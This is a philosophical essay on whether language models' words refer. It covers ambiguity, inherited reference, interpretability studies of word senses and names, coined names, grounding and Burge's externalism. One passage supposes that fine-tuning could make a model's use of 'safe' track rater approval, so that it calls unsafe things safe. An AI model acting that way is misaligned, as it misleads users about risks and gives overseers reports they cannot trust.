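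Mallory argues that the machine's words don't literally refer, because it doesn't repeat them intentionally. But if the intention matters only because it ties later uses of a word to earlier ones, something else could provide the tie. People's words also don't seem to lose their reference when the intention lapses. If a man talking in his sleep mutters that Gödel was a thief, he hasn't accused anyone, but the name he muttered is still Gödel's. A sceptic can reply that the man formed the right intention years ago, when he learned the name, and that a model never did. The sceptic would still have to explain why only an intention could have created the tie.

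But human speakers' intentions also select between established uses of a name, which continuity with past usage can't do alone. Once the aardvark's owner has told her friends about her pet, "Napoleon" has two established uses in their circle. If one of them says that Napoleon was restless last night, either reading fits an existing use, and we would normally find out which is right by asking whom the speaker meant.

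## What settles the meaning of an ambiguous word in a model's output?

Hattiangadi and Schoubye use cases like that of the two Napoleons to argue that language models' outputs are meaningless. Many strings of words have more than one meaning, and the speaker's intention determines which one applies. In their view, language models lack such intentions, so nothing determines which meaning a model's output has.

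In Hattiangadi and Schoubye's main example, a speaker called Sita says "A bat is stuck in the window." She has glimpsed something there and taken it for the flying mammal, but everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat and naturally assumes she is talking about that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that Sita has said something false. If so, her intention determines what she said, rather than her listeners' interpretation, reasonable as it is.

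Other sentences leave more to settle. "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses" has at least four readings, since either woman could be wearing either woman's glasses. "Malik is quite tall" may be true of a 130 cm boy if the speaker is comparing him with other five-year-olds, but false if the speaker is comparing him with people in general. The meaning of "There is something in the boot" depends on whether the speaker is using British or Canadian English. They argue that if a model printed one of these sentences without a relevant intention, there would be no fact about what it had said.

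These cases alone don't show that the outputs are meaningless. An ambiguous sentence has only a few possible meanings, even if nothing selects between them. If there is no bat of any kind in the window, "A bat is stuck in the window" is false on both readings, and it would be odd to deny that it is false just because nobody chose one. Many of the words that models print, such as "hydrogen", are also hardly ambiguous.

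### From some words to all words

Hattiangadi and Schoubye therefore add a more general argument. Marks and sounds have meaning only by convention, and the conventions could have been different. Following the philosopher David Lewis, they argue that there are infinitely many possible languages, and so infinitely many ways to interpret any set of marks. A speaker has to adopt one set of conventions, and they hold that this takes intentions and beliefs. Intentions are not enough by themselves, since nobody in Toronto can say "boot" for the luggage space of a car and expect people to understand. But on their view, even "hydrogen" would have no meaning without intentions.

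This argument moves from choosing between existing conventions to choosing among all possible ones. Something has to settle whether a model's "boot" follows British or Canadian use, because its training text contains both. But the text contains no uses from a possible language in which "boot" means a teapot, so nothing has to rule that language out each time the model prints the word. And even if people needed intentions to set up English, later users may not need them, as Grindrod argues. The general argument is therefore weaker than the argument from ambiguity, which still needs an answer.

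The intentions and beliefs that Hattiangadi and Schoubye require can be implicit, as they can on the least demanding reading of Kripke's condition. Having an implicit belief about what a word means is having a concept that corresponds to the word. Sita knows both meanings of "bat", so she has one concept for the animal and another for the equipment. An implicit intention is a connection from such a concept to behaviour. If a thought containing the animal concept leads Sita to say "bat", she implicitly intends the animal, and her word refers to it. She doesn't need a deliberate plan, so the standard is easier for a machine to meet than it first appears.

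Readers do understand something when a model prints a sentence about bats, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye call it *ersatz meaning*. The reader in effect pretends that a competent speaker produced the words, as Sita might if she found her sentence in an ant trail. Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether any mammals can fly, and it replies that a bat is a mammal and can fly. The reader takes "bat" to mean the animal because only that reading answers the question and is likely to teach the reader something. Taking it to mean sports equipment would be unreasonable, but strictly speaking it would not be a misunderstanding, because the chatbot didn't mean anything by the word.

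Like Mallory's make-believe, ersatz meaning explains how people can learn from words that mean nothing. It fits less well with the way chatbots correct misreadings. If the reader asks whether the bat is willow or ash, a good chatbot will point out that it was describing an animal. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can say that this correction is just another string for the reader to interpret. But something in the model produced the correction before the reader interpreted it, and the same thing may select a meaning for "bat".

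### One name, many bearers

Ambiguity is a special problem for the view that models inherit reference, because one string can belong to many causal chains. "Peano" is an easy case, since nearly everyone who wrote the name meant the same man. Cappelen and Dever suggest that a name refers to its dominant causal source. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that millions of people are called Muhammad, so the name may have no dominant source, in which case it would refer to nobody. If the dominant source is instead a famous boxer, a chatbot that tells a bank customer called Muhammad his credit score would be talking about the boxer.

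Both outcomes depend on assuming that the name has the same source every time the model prints it. Nobody assumes this about a teacher with two pupils called Muhammad. A defender of inheritance needs a condition that applies to each occurrence of the name. One such condition is that a name in an output continues the chain on which that output depends.

Suppose a model answers a question about Muhammad Ali's fights. Its answer would have been very different if the training text had contained nothing about Ali, but much the same if the text had contained nothing about the economist Muhammad Yunus. The name in this answer therefore continues the chain that leads to Ali. The bank's chatbot got its customer's name and score from bank records that somebody included in its prompt, so its "Muhammad" continues a chain that runs through those records to the customer. Hattiangadi and Schoubye come close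 to allowing this when they make an exception for a model whose "tall" piggybacks on something the user wrote.

Although this condition doesn't mention intentions, it requires that what the model learned about Ali and what it learned about Yunus have separate effects on its output. If the model had blended everything it read under the name "Muhammad", an answer might depend equally on what it learned about each man and continue neither chain.

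### Does "bat" always get the same vector?

Hattiangadi and Schoubye think that models blend the different uses of a word because the token "bat" gets the same vector, or list of numbers, whether it stands for the animal or the equipment. A state involving that vector, they say, can't settle which of the two an output is about. They cite Lake and Murphy's *Word meaning in minds and machines* (2020), which says that the vector for "bank" in isolation must somehow capture several meanings. But the paper adds that once a model has processed the word in "She swims toward the bank", its hidden representation should resolve to the side of a river. So the token has the same vector across uses only at the start, before the model processes its context.

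A small example shows the difference. Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough here, the first for wildlife and the second for sport. Let (1, 0) stand for the animal sense of "bat" and (0, 1) for the equipment. *Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy* (2025) explains that a fixed vector for an ambiguous word is roughly the average of the vectors for its senses, weighted by how common each sense is. If both are equally common, the vector for "bat" is

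0.5 × (1, 0) + 0.5 × (0, 1) = (0.5, 0.5).

The model starts from this vector for "bat" in both "cave bat" and "baseball bat". It then processes the text in a series of steps called layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention adds information from the surrounding words to each word's vector. Suppose "cave" has the vector (2, 0), "baseball" has (0, 2), and attention adds half of the neighbouring word's vector to that of "bat".

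- In "cave bat", the new vector is (0.5, 0.5) + 0.5 × (2, 0) = (1.5, 0.5).
- In "baseball bat", it is (0.5, 0.5) + 0.5 × (0, 2) = (0.5, 1.5).

Researchers often measure how far apart two vectors a and b are by their cosine distance, 1 − (a · b)/(|a||b|), which is 0 when they point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles. For the two uses of "bat", the distance was 0 before this step and is now 1 − 1.5/2.5 = 0.4. A real model learns how much weight to give each word and what information to pass on, and it repeats the process over many layers.

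In *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation*, Marques, Heitmann and colleagues (2026) base a method on this fact. They track a word such as "current" across articles on physics, economics and geography. Every occurrence starts from the same vector, apart from information about its position, so any separation between occurrences in later layers must come from the context.

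### What the experiments found

The idea that context separates a word's senses predates chatbots. In *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT*, Coenen, Reif and colleagues (2019) tested BERT, a model that fills gaps in text. Using sentences in which people had labelled the senses of words, they averaged the model's vectors for each sense and assigned each new occurrence of a word to the sense with the nearest average. This method scored 71.1 out of 100, against 64.8 for always guessing the most common sense. When they joined pairs of sentences that used a word in different senses, such as "went to London" and "went prone on his stomach", the share of vectors closer to the wrong sense rose from 2.43 to 8.23 per cent. Context can therefore also pull a vector towards the wrong meaning.

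Models that write text are more relevant here. In *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) studied the small model GPT-2 using 1,112 pairs of sentences. Half of the pairs used a word in two senses, such as outer "space" and the "space" between someone's teeth, and the other half used it in one. The researchers used a second network to break GPT-2's internal activity into simpler features, then checked whether the most active feature changed when the word's meaning did. It did so more reliably in deeper layers, and more reliably in the output of attention than in the other parts of a layer, which fits the example of the two bats.

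In *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026) measured the cosine distance between two uses of a word in three text-generating models, using about 160 sentence pairs per model. The distance was largest in the middle layers.

| Model | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small (mean) | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
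| Llama-3.2-3B (median) | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-32B (median) | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.42 |

Not all of this distance reflects meaning. These models process text from left to right, so in the sample sentence "The bank of the river was muddy", the vector for "bank" can't yet reflect the river. As a control, Scott and colleagues compared "cat" in "The cat chased the mouse" with "cat" in "The mouse chased the cat". The distance in Llama's middle layers was only 0.22, so word order doesn't explain the separation. But two unrelated sentences about river banks would have been a better control, because the cat sentences share all their words while the bank sentences share few.

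Scott and colleagues also moved the vector for an ambiguous word from one sentence into another and let the model finish its computation. When they did this in late layers, about 95 per cent of the ten most likely next tokens matched those for the sentence the vector came from. They seem to have read the prediction at the ambiguous word itself, where the model computes it from the moved vector, so a high match in late layers is to be expected. The middle layers are more informative because much of the computation is still to come. The match there was 66 to 79 per cent, compared with 23 to 34 per cent in early layers. The vector at an ambiguous word thus affects what the model prints next, although it carries other information about the sentence as well as the word's sense.

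The evidence most relevant to the problem of "Muhammad" concerns names. In *On Entity Identification in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) used about 160,000 sentences to test whether five models keep different bearers of a name apart. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models scored between 0.8 and 0.9 at their best layers. Llama-2 7B scored 0.38 at the start and 0.87 by layer 8. Representations of the country of Georgia and the American state began mixed together and ended up clearly separate.

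Sakata and colleagues then took the vector for a mention of, say, San Diego and substituted it for X in the question "Does X refer to A or B?", with San Diego and San Francisco as the options. A larger version of Llama-2 chose correctly about 74 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The vector therefore carries information about the bearer that the model can use.

This evidence also has limits. Sakata and colleagues simplified the vectors with a technique that uses the correct answers to find the most helpful directions, so the scores show that the information is present, but not that it is prominent. They also left out anything with fewer than five mentions, which must exclude nearly everyone named Muhammad. A model can hardly have learned to tell those people apart, so the name can refer to one of them only through the conversation. The evidence on word senses is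 limited too. Marques and colleagues cite recent work in which models keep failing on rare senses, and a 2025 study by Mosolova and colleagues in which no automatic method of grouping a word's uses without labels did better than assuming that each word has one sense. Models do separate senses, but not neatly along the divisions in a dictionary.

### Can such a state replace an intention?

By Hattiangadi and Schoubye's definition, Sita implicitly intends the animal if her concept of the animal leads her to say "bat". A model answering a question about flying mammals is in a different state from one discussing baseball, and this difference affects what it prints. By the same definition, the model's state looks rather like an implicit intention.

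The experiments mostly examine how a model processes an ambiguous word that is already in the text. Sita has a concept in mind before she says her word, and the corresponding state in a model is the one at the token before "bat". That state probably reflects the topic, because the model computes it from the whole conversation about flying mammals, but these experiments don't measure whether it does.

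Hattiangadi and Schoubye would probably reply that a model can track a difference between two senses without having two concepts. They argue that any set of vectors has infinitely many possible interpretations, and having two vectors for "bat" does not change that. Networks of the same type can process images, proteins or brain scans once someone has turned them into numbers. They say that nothing in the vectors marks them as standing for words, let alone for animals. At most, a model's state would track that this "bat" occurs with "cave" and "wings".

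That would be a good reply to the view that the vector alone gives the word its referent, but inheritance requires less of the vector. One chain of usage already leads to the animal and another to the equipment, and the model's state only has to determine which chain the output continues. Railway points can likewise send a train to Leeds or York without representing either city, because the tracks already lead there.

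Hattiangadi and Schoubye themselves describe a speaker who passes on a sense she did not select. Sita overhears that a bat is stuck in the window, has no idea which kind of bat is meant, and later reports that someone said so. They accept that the first speaker's intention gives her report a definite content. They think such uses are rare, and they could add that Sita is a person who defers to the first speaker. But that reply would change their objection from the claim that nothing selects a meaning for a model's ambiguous word to the claim that models cannot defer.

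They also object that a model's tokens are picked partly at random. When Sita chooses between words, all her options express the same belief, whereas a model's options may not. Chance may well lead a model to print "bird" instead of "bat", which would make the sentence false. But chance doesn't settle whether "bat" means the animal or the equipment, because the model would print the same word for either.

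### Selecting a word without intending it

Stone and Stojnić hold that even when people speak, the word they produce depends on which entry in their mental dictionary became active and where that entry came from, not on what they intend. This activation is automatic and sometimes goes wrong. They regard "racket" as two words with one spelling. The word for sports equipment goes back through French and Latin to an Arabic word for the palm of the hand, and the word for a noise began in Middle English as an imitation of the sound. They likewise regard the aardvark's "Napoleon" as a new word that happens to look like the emperor's name.

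This account agrees with Hattiangadi and Schoubye about what Sita said. She thought she saw an animal, so the entry for the animal became active. Her intention and the active entry give the same meaning, so this case can't show which of them matters. A slip such as "rats" for "cats" can, because the speaker means to talk about cats while the active entry is the one for rats, and the sentence is about rats.

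Stone and Stojnić think that training gives models something similar. To predict "tennis" and "serve" near some occurrences of "racket", and "din" and "banging" near others, a model has to move the vectors for those occurrences in different directions. When it later prints the word, one of these learned patterns is active, and its causal history leads back to people's use of one of the two words. On their view, the model needs neither a mind nor membership of a speech community. They cite two studies of BERT, the gap-filling model that Coenen and colleagues tested, as evidence that models select senses in this way. The newer results on models that write text support them better. However, a vector can also lie between two senses, and it is then unclear whether the model has selected either word.

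They argue that rules of language also settle what pronouns stand for. In "Phil tickled Stanley, and Liz poked him", "him" stands for Phil if Liz was reacting to what Phil did, and for Stanley if the sentence compares two things that happened to Stanley. A speaker can't simply override such rules. People find "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her" odd, even though the speaker obviously means Thatcher, because the comparison makes "her" stand for Reagan.

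If they are right, Hattiangadi and Schoubye overestimate what intentions do in the sentence about the red glasses. But something still has to settle whether a speaker has produced the sentence about Liz's reaction or the one that makes a comparison. Stone and Stojnić offer no evidence that a model's internal states distinguish readings like these, and the experiments on word senses don't test for it. When a model prints that Sita saw Maya and that she was wearing her red glasses, perhaps nothing in the model or the conversation settles who was wearing whose glasses. The user can ask, but the model may not settle on an answer until then.

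## Does reference survive new names, further training and machine-written text?

"Peano", "Napoleon" and "bat" had long human histories before any model printed them. But most sentences that models print are new, and models will make up names on request. Mandelkern and Linzen left open whether the history of old strings carries over to new ones. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, explain how it could, and then describe names to which no such history seems to carry over.

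They start from the psychologist Alison Gopnik's comparison of language models to libraries and printing presses, which pass on what people have said and contribute nothing of their own. Their version, which they call bibliotechnism, adds that models have no beliefs, desires or intentions.

If bibliotechnism is true, any meaning in a model's output must be derivative. When a biographer writes "Shakespeare", the name on the manuscript has basic reference because an agent produced it. The name in a printed copy of the book has derivative reference because it is causally connected to the manuscript. Nobody has to supervise this connection. If a loose page flies into a faulty photocopier that copies it by accident, the names on the copy still refer to the poet.

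Lederman and Mahowald consider a program that picks single words at random from its training text and prints them. They treat it as a photocopier that copies one word at a time, so its "Shakespeare" refers to Shakespeare. If the program happened to print "Shakespeare was born in 1564", they judge that the sentence as a whole would mean nothing, because only luck put the words in that order and the program did not copy the "glue" that holds a sentence together.

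A slightly better program replaces each name in a sentence with a random name from its training text. From the sentence about Shakespeare it might produce "Plato was born in 1564", which takes its structure from one human text and its name from another. Perhaps nobody has ever written that sentence, but it is a false statement about Plato and not gibberish.

A language model doesn't start from a sentence whose structure it could keep, so Lederman and Mahowald look for a more general property that passes from the training text to the output. Grammar isn't enough, since "You apply the toy and serve fighter hair into the blackmail" is grammatical. They choose intelligibility. A string is intelligible in English if it is possible for someone to understand it in line with the conventions of English. They also propose a rough test of whether a model is sensitive to a property P of its training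 text:

- If the training text had P, would the output reliably have P?
- If the training text lacked P, would the output reliably lack P?

Modern models seem to pass this test for intelligibility. They nearly always produce text that people can understand, and they would produce gibberish if developers trained them on gibberish. False sentences are as intelligible as true ones, so a model can make factual errors and still pass.

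This account also works for the bigram models that Grindrod wanted to exclude. Lederman and Mahowald can say that the words in these models' output refer, but that the longer sentences probably express nothing. When such a model prints "Shakespeare wrote plays", its choice of "plays" depends on "wrote" but not on "Shakespeare".

### Who is Marion Starlight?

Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a real historical figure, invent a new name for that person and give some facts about them. GPT-4 described "Marion Starlight", an 18th-century figure who wrote a famous pamphlet against the French monarchy, had a role in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. They take the name to refer to Robespierre. But if the model did the task properly, nobody had used this name for Robespierre before, so the name had no earlier reference to inherit.

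In their other example, a model draws a picture out of keyboard characters, names its parts and then describes the picture using those names. Unlike Robespierre, who already had a name, the parts did not exist until the model drew them, so nobody could have referred to them before under any name.

Human intentions might still give the words reference if they come from somewhere other than the training text. Lederman and Mahowald consider several sources and find fault with each.

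| Whose intentions might make the new name refer? | Objection |
|---|---|
| People who rate answers in post-training | A model without this training could probably do the task well enough for its names to have an equal claim to refer. |
| The model's developers | One team might build a model as a chatbot, and another might build the same model to measure how probable sentences are. It would be odd if only the first team's model printed names that refer. |
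| The user who asks for the name | The name would seem to refer even if a random process had produced the prompt. |
| The reader of the reply | A frog might croak something like "rain" only on nights before rain. Listeners could learn from it, but the croak wouldn't be the English word. |

The frog is aimed at Cappelen and Dever, whose rule depends on what an interpreter can come to know.

The objection about the user is the weakest. By Lederman and Mahowald's own account, a random program that happens to print a sentence hasn't said anything. So it hasn't asked for a name either, and it is no longer obvious that the reply refers to Robespierre. A real user who asks for a name has arranged for the next name to stand for whoever the reply describes. Similarly, parents could agree to let a lottery machine pick their baby's name, and the machine would need no intentions.

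But the parents can see the baby, while the user doesn't know whom the model will choose. The description also fits Louis Antoine de Saint-Just fairly well, so it doesn't settle which man the name refers to. He too sat on the Committee, and he was guillotined on the same day as Robespierre. If "Marion Starlight" refers to Robespierre rather than Saint-Just, the difference has to come from the model, perhaps because its reply depended on what people had written about Robespierre. If the reply drew equally on writing about both men, the name may not refer to either.

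Names in computer programs are a simpler case. A model that writes a program names functions and files, and may go on using those names for hours. The rules of the programming language attach a name to a function as soon as the model defines it, whatever anyone intends. English has looser conventions of this kind, such as labelling a diagram or writing "let's call it X", and a model could inherit these conventions even when the name is new. Lederman and Mahowald could answer that the conventions work only for speakers who mean what they say, since an actor who names a ship on stage hasn't named anything. They point out, fairly, that anyone who denies that models have intentions needs a theory of how a name can begin without an intention.

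They themselves suggest that models may have intentions after all. According to interpretationism, a view they trace to Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. The hypothesis must make accurate predictions in a wide range of circumstances, and the predictions must be easy to work out. An apple's "desire to fall" explains nothing, because there is no independent way to say when the apple wants to fall. But if a user tells a model that Lu is a professor of French history, the model will readily print that Lu teaches, holds office hours and reads French. Nobody could predict this from the model's weights and training text, although they explain it correctly. It is easy to predict from the hypothesis that the model believes Lu is a professor of French history.

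If models have intentions, ordinary theories of naming explain how "Marion Starlight" refers, so Lederman and Mahowald count the case as some evidence that they do, though no more than that. They doubt that models are conscious. They also have some sympathy for keeping bibliotechnism and denying that the coined names refer. That would only slightly weaken the claim that models inherit reference, since nearly all the names a model prints already had bearers.

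### The same strings with other meanings

Hattiangadi and Schoubye object to the earlier part of the account, about old words in new sentences. Suppose the people who wrote the training text had spoken English*, a language with the same grammar as English but very different meanings, and had written the same strings. A model trained on their writing would plausibly learn the same weights and print the same replies. Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that models are sensitive to statistical patterns that happen to accompany intelligibility, rather than to intelligibility itself.

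The example doesn't quite test this. People who speak English* can understand both the training text and the model's replies, just as we can, though the meanings differ between the two languages. Baggio and Murphy's model that learns only from ant trails that happen to look like writing is a better example, because nobody wrote its training text and its replies would be as meaningless as the trails.

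But a photocopier would fail this test too. It responds to dark marks on paper, and would copy a page of English* or a picture of an ant trail in the same way as a page of English. Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree that a photocopy of *Silent Spring* means what Rachel Carson's text means, because the machine started from her text and didn't significantly alter it. So a device can preserve meaning without being able to detect it. A copy is in the same language as its original, so copies of an English page and an English* page are in different languages even if they look identical. A defender of inheritance can say the same about the two models.

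Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that a model, unlike a copier, rearranges its material. They compare the model to a person who copies out *Silent Spring* so carelessly that the result loses Carson's meaning. This worry is reasonable for whole sentences, and the "glue" is meant to address it. It matters less for names, because a name in a badly garbled copy still refers to whomever it referred to in the original.

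They also raise a dilemma about what it takes to understand a string. If a reader only has to apply the conventions of some possible language, any string is intelligible, and a model's output has only the ersatz meaning that readers give it. If the reader's interpretation has to match the producer's, a model's output is unintelligible, because the model has no interpretation to match. But a reader can instead follow the conventions of the people who wrote the training text. Readers do something similar with a photocopy, even though the photocopier has no interpretation of the text.

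Hattiangadi and Schoubye list Jessica Pepp, along with Lederman and Mahowald, among those who think a model's words could have derived meaning even though the model has no communicative intentions. Pepp's *Reference without intentions in large language models* (2025) starts from Kripke's and Keith Donnellan's critiques of description theories. A theory that drops the intention Kripke required can explain names that models borrow more easily than names they coin.

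### How "Madagascar" moved

Even a borrowed name can change its reference, as "Madagascar" did. In the story Evans quoted, Marco Polo misunderstood a report from Malay or Arab sailors and applied their name for part of the mainland to the island now called Madagascar. He meant to use the name as they did, so at first he was wrong about where Madagascar was, and a sailor could have corrected him. But later travellers and map-makers used the name as they visited and charted the island, and eventually it came to refer to the island.

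Post-training might do something similar to a model's words. Koch's argument relies on developers training models to continue human usage, but post-training has other aims. Suppose a company's raters confuse hydroxyzine, an antihistamine, with hydralazine, which lowers blood pressure. They reward answers that describe hydralazine under the name "hydroxyzine", until the model reliably prints that hydroxyzine lowers blood pressure. Has the model made a false statement about hydroxyzine, or a true statement about hydralazine under a new name?

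It is much more plausible that the statement is false. Pharmacists still use "hydroxyzine" for the antihistamine, and a user who asks about hydroxyzine has that drug. The model is like Polo before his mistake changed anyone else's usage. The name would come to refer to the other drug only if people adopted the mistake and used "hydroxyzine" when prescribing and taking that drug. If a few thousand bad ratings could change what the name refers to by themselves, a company could make its model's errors true by training them in more thoroughly.

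Ordinary post-training probably strengthens a model's ties to common usage, because raters read the answers as English and reward those that are right or helpful when read that way. The ties are weaker when developers reward a model only for reaching the correct solution, regardless of what it writes along the way. If nobody has to understand the intermediate text, a word in it could acquire a new use, such as marking an idea to come back to. Whether the word would then *stand for* something new depends on whether training can give it new content.

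### Causes and functions

In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) give an account of how training can do this. They ask what a model's internal states are about, and then what the outputs those states help produce are about. They focus on referential grounding, the connection between a representation and the thing it represents. People also use "grounding" for a representation's connection with sensory and motor representations, with other words, with what two speakers share, or with a body of knowledge. They argue that these other kinds of grounding all connect one representation to another, and so don't explain how any representation comes to be about the world.

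To refer to things in the world, a model's internal states need a causal link to them and a function that makes error possible, such as helping a frog catch flies. Coelho Mollo and Millière trace such functions to a history of selection, and training selects internal states as evolution selects traits. When developers fine-tune a model to give accurate answers, training keeps the states that help it do so, and those states help because they carry information about the world.

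Lederman and Mahowald object that models without human feedback also produce apparently meaningful text. Coelho Mollo and Millière tentatively reply, in a later post on the Brains Blog (*Coelho Mollo and Millière: The Vector Grounding Problem*), that learning to predict text is sometimes enough. For example, a model trained only to predict legal moves in a board game may come to track the position of the pieces, because this helps it predict the next move.

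This is hard to extend from board games to ordinary names. Nearly all recorded moves are legal, so a model that tracks the board also predicts the record. But people write many false things about Peano, and a model trained only to predict text does better by reproducing a popular mistake than by correcting it. Prediction may therefore select states for tracking what people write about Peano rather than Peano himself. Fine-tuning for accuracy does select for the truth, at least when the raters know it.

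If the raters don't know it, or reward answers that please them, fine-tuning may select for something else. For example, the state that leads a model to print "safe" might come to track whether raters approve. The word "safe" in its replies would still mean the same thing, because users would be reading an English word with an English history, and the model would be calling unsafe things safe. So post-training can change what a model's internal states are about more easily than what its words stand for.

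In *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, Cojocariu (2026) agrees that only referential grounding matters here, but objects that Coelho Mollo and Millière have given another description of grounding rather than grounding itself. It is unclear what would satisfy this objection, since the same complaint could apply to any theory of how states come to be about things. Coelho Mollo and Millière's selection condition does at least explain how a state can be wrong.

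### Cameras, robots and agents

Many current models take in images, and some control robots, but the final version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026) argues that neither images nor a body is necessary or sufficient for a model's states to be about the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière had already used a thought experiment in their 2023 version to support the claim that they are not sufficient. In it, developers fit millions of people at birth with an implant, the sensorigraph, that records everything each person sees, hears and does. They then train a network to predict the next few seconds of the recordings. The network would learn intricate connections between words, sights and movements, but like a text-only model, it would learn from records of people's interactions with the world without having any of its own.

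On their view, reference depends on what training selects for. If an engineer attaches a language model to a robot and uses it only to translate instructions into commands, the robot's movements do not help the model's words refer. In the blog post, they contrast this setup with newer systems such as Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π-series, whose developers train them jointly on images, language, readings of the robot's position and records of its actions. Some internal states survive this training because they help the robot change its surroundings as intended.

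A robot that learns "mug" partly by picking up mugs depends less on what people have written about them. Such contact could also let the robot change what the word refers to. On Devitt's account, the reference of "Madagascar" changed through people applying the name to things, which a text-only model can't do. A robot that regularly fetched tumblers when its owners asked for mugs would at first be making a mistake. If the owners stopped correcting it and began to call tumblers "mugs" themselves, the word's reference might change in that household.

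Systems that use tools also raise the question of what has the content. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest the underlying model, a planning module or the whole system over time. The system's words can refer whichever of these has it, but names may now pass between the system's parts. One agent might name a bug it has found and save the name in a file for another agent. The second agent then borrows the name from the first, so the chain consists entirely of machines.

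### Learning a name from a machine

People already pick up names from machines. Suppose a student first comes across "Peano" in a chatbot's reply and asks a teacher who he was. The student is surely asking about Peano. This is easy to explain if the chatbot's word referred to him. Hattiangadi and Schoubye, who think it referred to nobody, could say that the student intends to use the name as the people who wrote the training text used it. But then the model has at least passed on the connection to Peano that makes the student's question about him.

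The same reasoning applies to a model that learns from another model's output. If a copy of a copy still refers, a name should be able to pass through several generations of models. But it may not survive the loss of detail. In 2024 Shumailov and colleagues found that when developers train models indiscriminately on the output of earlier models, the rarer parts of the original data disappear, an effect known as model collapse. A name that few people use is among those rarer parts, so it might drop out altogether, or a later model might confuse its bearer with someone better known. Gerstgrasser and colleagues reported in the same year that developers can avoid the collapse if they keep the human text and add the machine-written text to it.

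*Technohybridism* (Liapis and Panagopoulos 2026) collects estimates of how much published writing now involves language models. Models processed at least 13.5 per cent of biomedical abstracts published in 2024. By late 2024, they had helped to write about 14 per cent of the text in United Nations press releases and up to 24 per cent of the text in corporate ones. These shares may well have grown since. They don't measure how much of a model's *training* text is machine-written, which could be less, because developers filter what they collect, or more, because developers also generate text specifically for training. And a scientist who uses a model to polish an abstract still reads and signs it, so the names in it also have a human user.

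Liapis and Panagopoulos focus less on whether models inherit meaning than on how model output affects the community's language. If a community's practice partly fixes what words stand for, as externalists hold, then a technology that takes part in the practice could change it. They argue that this happens only if people take up a machine's wording and keep using it, which institutions can speed up by putting the wording into templates and style guides. They also point out that many people now use the same few models, so the changes push in the same direction. A popular model could within a week give millions of people the same wrong idea of what a name stands for, much faster than Marco Polo, who misled people one reader at a time.

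The evidence so far is mainly about which words people choose. Liapis and Panagopoulos cite a preprint by Yakura and colleagues, who found that words typical of ChatGPT have become more common in unscripted speech since its release, and that people adopt a chatbot's vocabulary after brief exposure. Other experiments they cite found that writing with a model makes different people's texts more alike, and that its suggestions move Indian writers towards Western styles. These changes in vocabulary and style are not changes in reference. A person who starts saying "delve" because of a chatbot still means by it what other English speakers mean. Liapis and Panagopoulos accept that changes in the concepts behind words would matter more and are harder to establish.

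A change of reference is most likely where people stop checking words against things. Suppose that people who can't identify chanterelles came to rely on a model instead of experts. If the model had learned the word only from the writing of people like them, their deference would be circular. For a time the word would still refer to chanterelles because of its history. But if the model kept misidentifying a similar species as chanterelles, and people picked, sold and ate that species under the name for long enough, the word's reference could change, as that of "Madagascar" did. Mycologists who still examine the mushrooms could prevent this, as long as other people and the models' developers continued to defer to them.

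## Does a model that inherits reference encode what a user's request is about?

Burge (1979), in *Individualism and the mental*, argued that a community's use of a word also helps to determine what its members think, even when they misunderstand the word. For people who defer to mycologists about the word "chanterelle", then, even their thoughts about chanterelles may depend partly on how mycologists use the word. If Burge is right, part of what a user asks a model for depends on facts outside the user's head, and a model might miss that part even though its own words refer.

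The argument has three steps. In the first, a patient has had arthritis for years and has many ordinary beliefs about it, such as that it hurts more in his wrists and fingers than in his ankles, that stiffening joints are a symptom, and that it is better than liver cancer. He also thinks it has spread to his thigh, and he tells his doctor so. The doctor replies that this is impossible because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints, a definition he could have found in any dictionary. The patient is surprised, gives up his view and asks what might be wrong with his thigh.

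Burge then imagines the same patient living the same life, with the same sensations, bodily events, and words heard and spoken, but in a community where doctors, dictionaries and informed laypeople also use "arthritis" for various ailments outside the joints. When this patient says he has arthritis in his thigh, he is using the word correctly.

In the last step, Burge argues that the patient in the other community probably has no beliefs about arthritis at all. His word "arthritis" doesn't mean arthritis, no other word he knows does, and it is hard to see where else he could have got the idea. Philosophers often call the wider ailment his word refers to "tharthritis". So one patient has a false belief about arthritis and the other has a belief about tharthritis, although nothing inside them differs. Burge adds that the doctor's correction doesn't create this difference, since the patient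 could have died on first voicing his fear.

The argument depends mainly on a premise that Speaks (2004) states in *The case for externalism*. If one belief is true and another is false, and the relevant facts are the same apart from those about language, then the two beliefs have different contents. The thigh and its ailment are the same in both communities, but the belief is false in one and true in the other.

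### A belief about a word, or a private concept?

Internalists hold that what people think depends only on what is inside them, so they have to redescribe the patient's belief. One option is to say that the belief is about a word, and that his mistake is thinking "arthritis" is the right name for what he has in his thigh. *Mental arthritis* (Iacona, 1999) reformulates the case along these lines.

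The other option is to attribute a private concept to the patient. Crane (1991) argues in *All The Difference in the World* that the patient is disposed to behave the same way in both communities, so there is no reason to think his concepts differ. On this view, he has the concept of tharthritis in both, and his belief about his thigh is true. In our community he merely uses the wrong word to express it. Kent Bach and Gabriel Segal defend similar views.

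Burge answers that we normally interpret people's words in their standard sense, even when they only partly understand them, because people who use public words accept responsibility for following the conventions that govern those words. If the patient had a private concept and a true belief, he should tell the doctor that she has misunderstood him, but instead he gives up his view. The redescription would also apply to his other beliefs, so when he says his father had arthritis, he would be talking about tharthritis too.

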